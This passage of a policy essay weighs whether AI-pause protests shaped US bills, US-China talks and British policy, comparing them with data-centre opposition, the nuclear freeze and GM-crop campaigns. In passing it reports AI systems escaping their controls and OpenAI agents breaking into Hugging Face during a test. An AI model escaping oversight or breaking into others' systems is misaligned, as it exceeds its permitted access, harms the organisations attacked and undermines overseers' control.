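The bill came almost seven weeks before the October walkout, so the walkout cannot have prompted it. Irreplaceable quoted Sanders's announcement on its page for the walkout, so the campaigners were partly supporting a senator who already agreed with them. PauseAI had been asking for a pause since 2023 and may have helped make the idea familiar. But Sanders's office justified the bill by citing recent incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their controls or got into other organisations' computers.

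Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is unlikely to become law, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted, and the midterm elections improved its chances only slightly. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump would almost certainly veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

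Many Democrats would probably not support a federal freeze. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, in September to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, but wanting safeguards does not necessarily mean wanting a freeze. Johnson argued that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Unless Trump changes his mind, a federal freeze is very unlikely before he leaves office in January 2029, the year Irreplaceable hopes to pass a law.

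### Three bills that would regulate the labs

Three less drastic bills have better prospects. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Bill | Sponsors | Closest provision to a pause |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | As introduced in July, officials could suspend a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
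| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | No advanced model could go on sale without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Officials could limit how fast a lab's models become more capable |

Under these bills, labs could mostly keep training unless officials found a reason to stop them, whereas a pause would stop every lab unless someone showed that it was safe to continue. The MONITOR Act requires approval when a company wants to release a model, which may be too late to prevent the danger protesters fear most. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were using a model the company had not released.

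The same problem affects the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It may therefore not cover the break-in, which began during a test.

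The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the marchers want. Government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models before the companies used them internally. Hashim and colleagues think officials could also use the bill to ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028.

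None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What the sponsors say persuaded them

The sponsors have explained their reasons in several public statements without mentioning a march, a blockade or a hunger strike. When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline, Jacobs talked about models that hack other companies, and Beyer talked about incidents and expert warnings (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) credited experts and industry executives,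 and wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years.

According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trahan decided to support federal legislation because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that she and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a 269-page draft on 4 June. Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act in July. The draft came before the July march in San Francisco and the news of the Hugging Face break-in, so neither can have inspired it, though the break-in made it more urgent.

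Politicians' silence about protesters is only weak evidence that the protests had no effect, because a legislator who wants Republican votes has good reason to quote an AI company's chief executive and avoid mentioning people who chain doors. But the dates generally support the sponsors' accounts.

The influence of protest by lab employees is easier to trace. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Trahan said it was time for Congress to act because safety researchers were quitting and powerful models were escaping, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax's *Majoritatea americanilor ce suspendarea dezvoltării IA*. Current staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Sanders's bill. Legislators would find it much harder to dismiss these employees as uninformed than marchers, because the employees build the models.

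Public opinion probably mattered too. Sanders cited a poll to support his ban, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have cared only about their electricity bills.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. Six weeks later, after AI safety advocates had criticised the draft, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed tougher rules, including government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a powerful new model to build its successor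 (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

Trahan also made a concession on state AI laws. Her June draft would have overridden many of them for three years, but by November she wanted to keep any that were stricter than the federal law. AI safety researchers and child safety groups had objected in detail to the original provision, and their objections are a more likely cause of the change than marches about extinction risk.

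### A treaty between Washington and Beijing

On 14 November, Stop the AI Race asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a ban on superintelligence at their meeting in Shenzhen five days later, but they did not. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

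That understanding extends one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in September, before the rally, the two governments had already set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet again by November, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. The dialogue's name is misleading, because Trump calls all AI "super intelligence". He told reporters after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

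An incident channel is still useful, and MIRI's proposal for reaching a treaty also starts with limited promises and warnings between the two countries. But the Shenzhen talks did not bring a ban closer, and there is no reason to think the rallies influenced the talks.

### Britain after the cyberattack

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made a proposal that looks more like the protesters' demands. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. He called for an "urgent international agreement" on AI and said he would pursue it when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies next year, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

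IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reported that Burnham wants to call the agreement the Manchester Compact and will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. His proposed safeguards cover human intervention, openness by developers, independent oversight and keeping AI away from bad actors. PauseAI UK has long wanted Britain to bring other countries together to agree a treaty that halts frontier training, but Burnham did not propose such a treaty. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block even a modest agreement.

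Burnham spoke nine days after PauseAI UK rallied outside his residence, so the timing suggests protest influence more strongly here than in the other government responses. But the cyber attack had disrupted the department only three days before he spoke. The day before he spoke, the AI Security Institute, a government research body, wrote to warn him that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reported that he read parts of the letter aloud to the MPs. The attack and the letter would probably have led him to say much the same without the protest.

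Pull the Plug's march on 5 December came too late to influence the announcement. The group wanted "people-led regulation", according to Anews, and ETV Bharat reported a call to pause data centre construction. Burnham's proposed safeguards include neither measure.

### How PauseAI combines marches with lobbying

PauseAI UK has had more success with individual MPs than with the government. Its members first emailed their own MPs about Google's late safety report. The group then proposed and helped organise a December 2025 debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber. By its own account, it sent a briefing to every MP and drafted some of the speeches, and several MPs who had signed its letter to Google spoke. The campaigners clearly influenced what politicians said, but Westminster Hall debates do not change the law, and a minister only has to reply.

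In February 2026 PauseAI trained organisers in Brussels for two days and held a public conference in the European Parliament. The speakers included Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, who helped lead the parliament's work on the EU's AI Act. Benifei argued that the EU could extend the code of practice under that law to models that companies use only internally. That would help with dangerous models that labs have not released. Several participants later met their own members of the European Parliament. Later that month, PauseAI UK marched in London with Pull the Plug.

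PauseAI UK's marches bring in volunteers, who can then write to their MPs. The group finds it easier to get people to sign up for a conference than for a protest, so it invites conference attendees to march as well. It eventually wants 10,000 volunteers, with 20 in every constituency ready to request a meeting together. Britain has 650 constituencies, so 10,000 volunteers would average about 15 in each, not 20, though 15 constituents who keep coming back could still get an MP's attention. The November march drew about 1.5 people per constituency, by the highest estimate.

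PauseAI UK's most achievable goal, much smaller than a pause, is an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make sure the AI Security Institute hears about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. Burnham now plans to pass the bill. If ministers accept the amendment, the group will have a good claim to some of the credit, because it proposed the change months before the attack on the pensions department made the issue topical.

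### Why opponents of data centres have won more

Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition in the United States, estimated that $64 billion of data-centre projects were blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Most of the first figure was for delayed projects, which developers may still build. The news site Heatmap counted only cancellations and found at least 25 in 2025 that followed local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

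Some local governments have also temporarily stopped accepting new data centre projects. DeKalb County, near Atlanta, adopted a moratorium in 2025 and extended it into 2026. Statewide bans are harder to get. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

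Local campaigns can succeed when a developer needs the local council's approval, as in Tucson, Arizona. In August 2025 the developer of a large data centre called Project Blue needed the city council to bring its site within the city limits, which would have given it access to city water. Residents packed public meetings to object, and all seven members of the council voted no.

The residents had three advantages over people who march on AI labs. They could put their case to the seven people making the decision, those seven could refuse permission without a new law, and the seven had to face the same residents at the next election. A lab in San Francisco needs no permit to start training a model, so its opponents have to persuade Congress to create a power to stop it, and then persuade officials to use it. Many of the people most worried about extinction also live in countries with no frontier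 lab.

Such victories are also easier to credit to protesters, because councils vote soon after hearing the objections and their members often explain their votes. But projects also fail because of financing problems or a shortage of electricity, so opponents cannot take credit for every cancellation.

But their victories may do little to slow AI. After losing in Tucson, Project Blue's developer continued with a revised plan outside the city limits. Blocking a project locally protects nearby residents, which is what most of them wanted, but it slows frontier training only if companies run out of places to build.

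The comparison suggests that campaigners for a pause should take the MONITOR Act seriously, even though it falls well short of their demand. If labs needed a licence to release a model, protesters could lobby the licensing official to refuse it.

### The nuclear freeze

Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement. It tells supporters that a million people "walked out" and filled New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982, and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The rally was on a Saturday, so most people there probably had not walked out of work to attend.

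The nuclear freeze movement made a demand similar to that for an AI pause. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to check that the other had stopped. As with an AI pause, both sides would have kept what they already had. But the freeze movement was much larger. Its Central Park rally drew roughly a thousand times as many people as the largest reported protest for an AI pause. In 1982 voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums on a freeze supported it.

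The nuclear freeze movement did not get a freeze. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected one that October. New American missiles arrived in West Germany the next month, despite enormous protests across western Europe. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. The Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing until about 1986.

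The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in December 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles, which went further than a freeze. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. Others emphasise Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, the weak Soviet economy and Reagan's horror of nuclear war. These explanations are compatible. The movement probably made arms control more attractive to politicians, but it needed a Soviet leader willing to negotiate. Irreplaceable leaves out the five years between the rally and the treaty, including the other events of that period.

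Campaigners against AI have a harder task in some ways than campaigners against nuclear weapons did. Two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons and could order their own forces to stop, whereas frontier models are built by private companies that expect to make a lot of money from them. A slowdown in AI would also be harder to verify, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot show what a data centre is computing. Finally, the two superpowers were roughly equal by the 1980s, but Trump believes that the United States is at least a year ahead in AI and sees a slowdown as a way for others to take that lead.

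The heads of several AI labs have asked the public to slow them down, which the makers of nuclear missiles did not do. This difference may help the AI campaigners.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops got much closer to what they wanted, with far smaller protests. American GM soya began arriving in Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people who ate beef. Greenpeace and other groups demanded labels, bans and an end to field trials. Activists pulled up experimental crops, usually in groups of a few dozen.

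Opinion was not hostile at first. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée in 1996, and it initially sold well. But by 1999 most of the large British chains were removing GM ingredients from their own brands. In June that year, five governments said they would block new approvals. The European Union approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but the ruling did little to bring the crops back. Farmers in the EU still grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

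In 2000, a jury cleared 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage after they had cut down GM maize on a Norfolk farm. The jury accepted their defence, allowed under English law, that they honestly believed they were protecting other people's property, such as neighbouring crops. That test was easier to meet than the one Wynd Kaufmyn faced in California, where a defendant's belief must also be reasonable.

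The campaign succeeded for some of the same reasons as the one in Tucson. Companies needed approval to sell a GM crop, and a minority of governments could block it. The sociologist Rachel Schurman argued that competition also made supermarkets vulnerable, since none wanted to be the last chain selling food that shoppers distrusted. Removing GM ingredients cost supermarkets little because they could buy ordinary soya instead, and shoppers couldn't taste the difference.

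AI labs have fewer weaknesses of this kind. More than a billion people use AI, and many would notice at once if it disappeared. A company that relies on a frontier model has no substitute equivalent to ordinary soya, although it could keep using the model it already has. This makes a pause easier to argue for than a ban, since customers would give up only improvements they had not yet seen.

Europe's refusal of genetically modified (GM) crops also did not stop their spread. Farmers worldwide planted about 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and about 190 million in 2019, and Europe imports large amounts of GM soya to feed its animals. Europeans who did not want to eat GM food could still count the campaign as a success, because what farmers grew in Iowa did not affect what they ate. A European ban on training frontier models would not protect anyone in the same way if a lab in California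 or Beijing lost control of a superintelligence.
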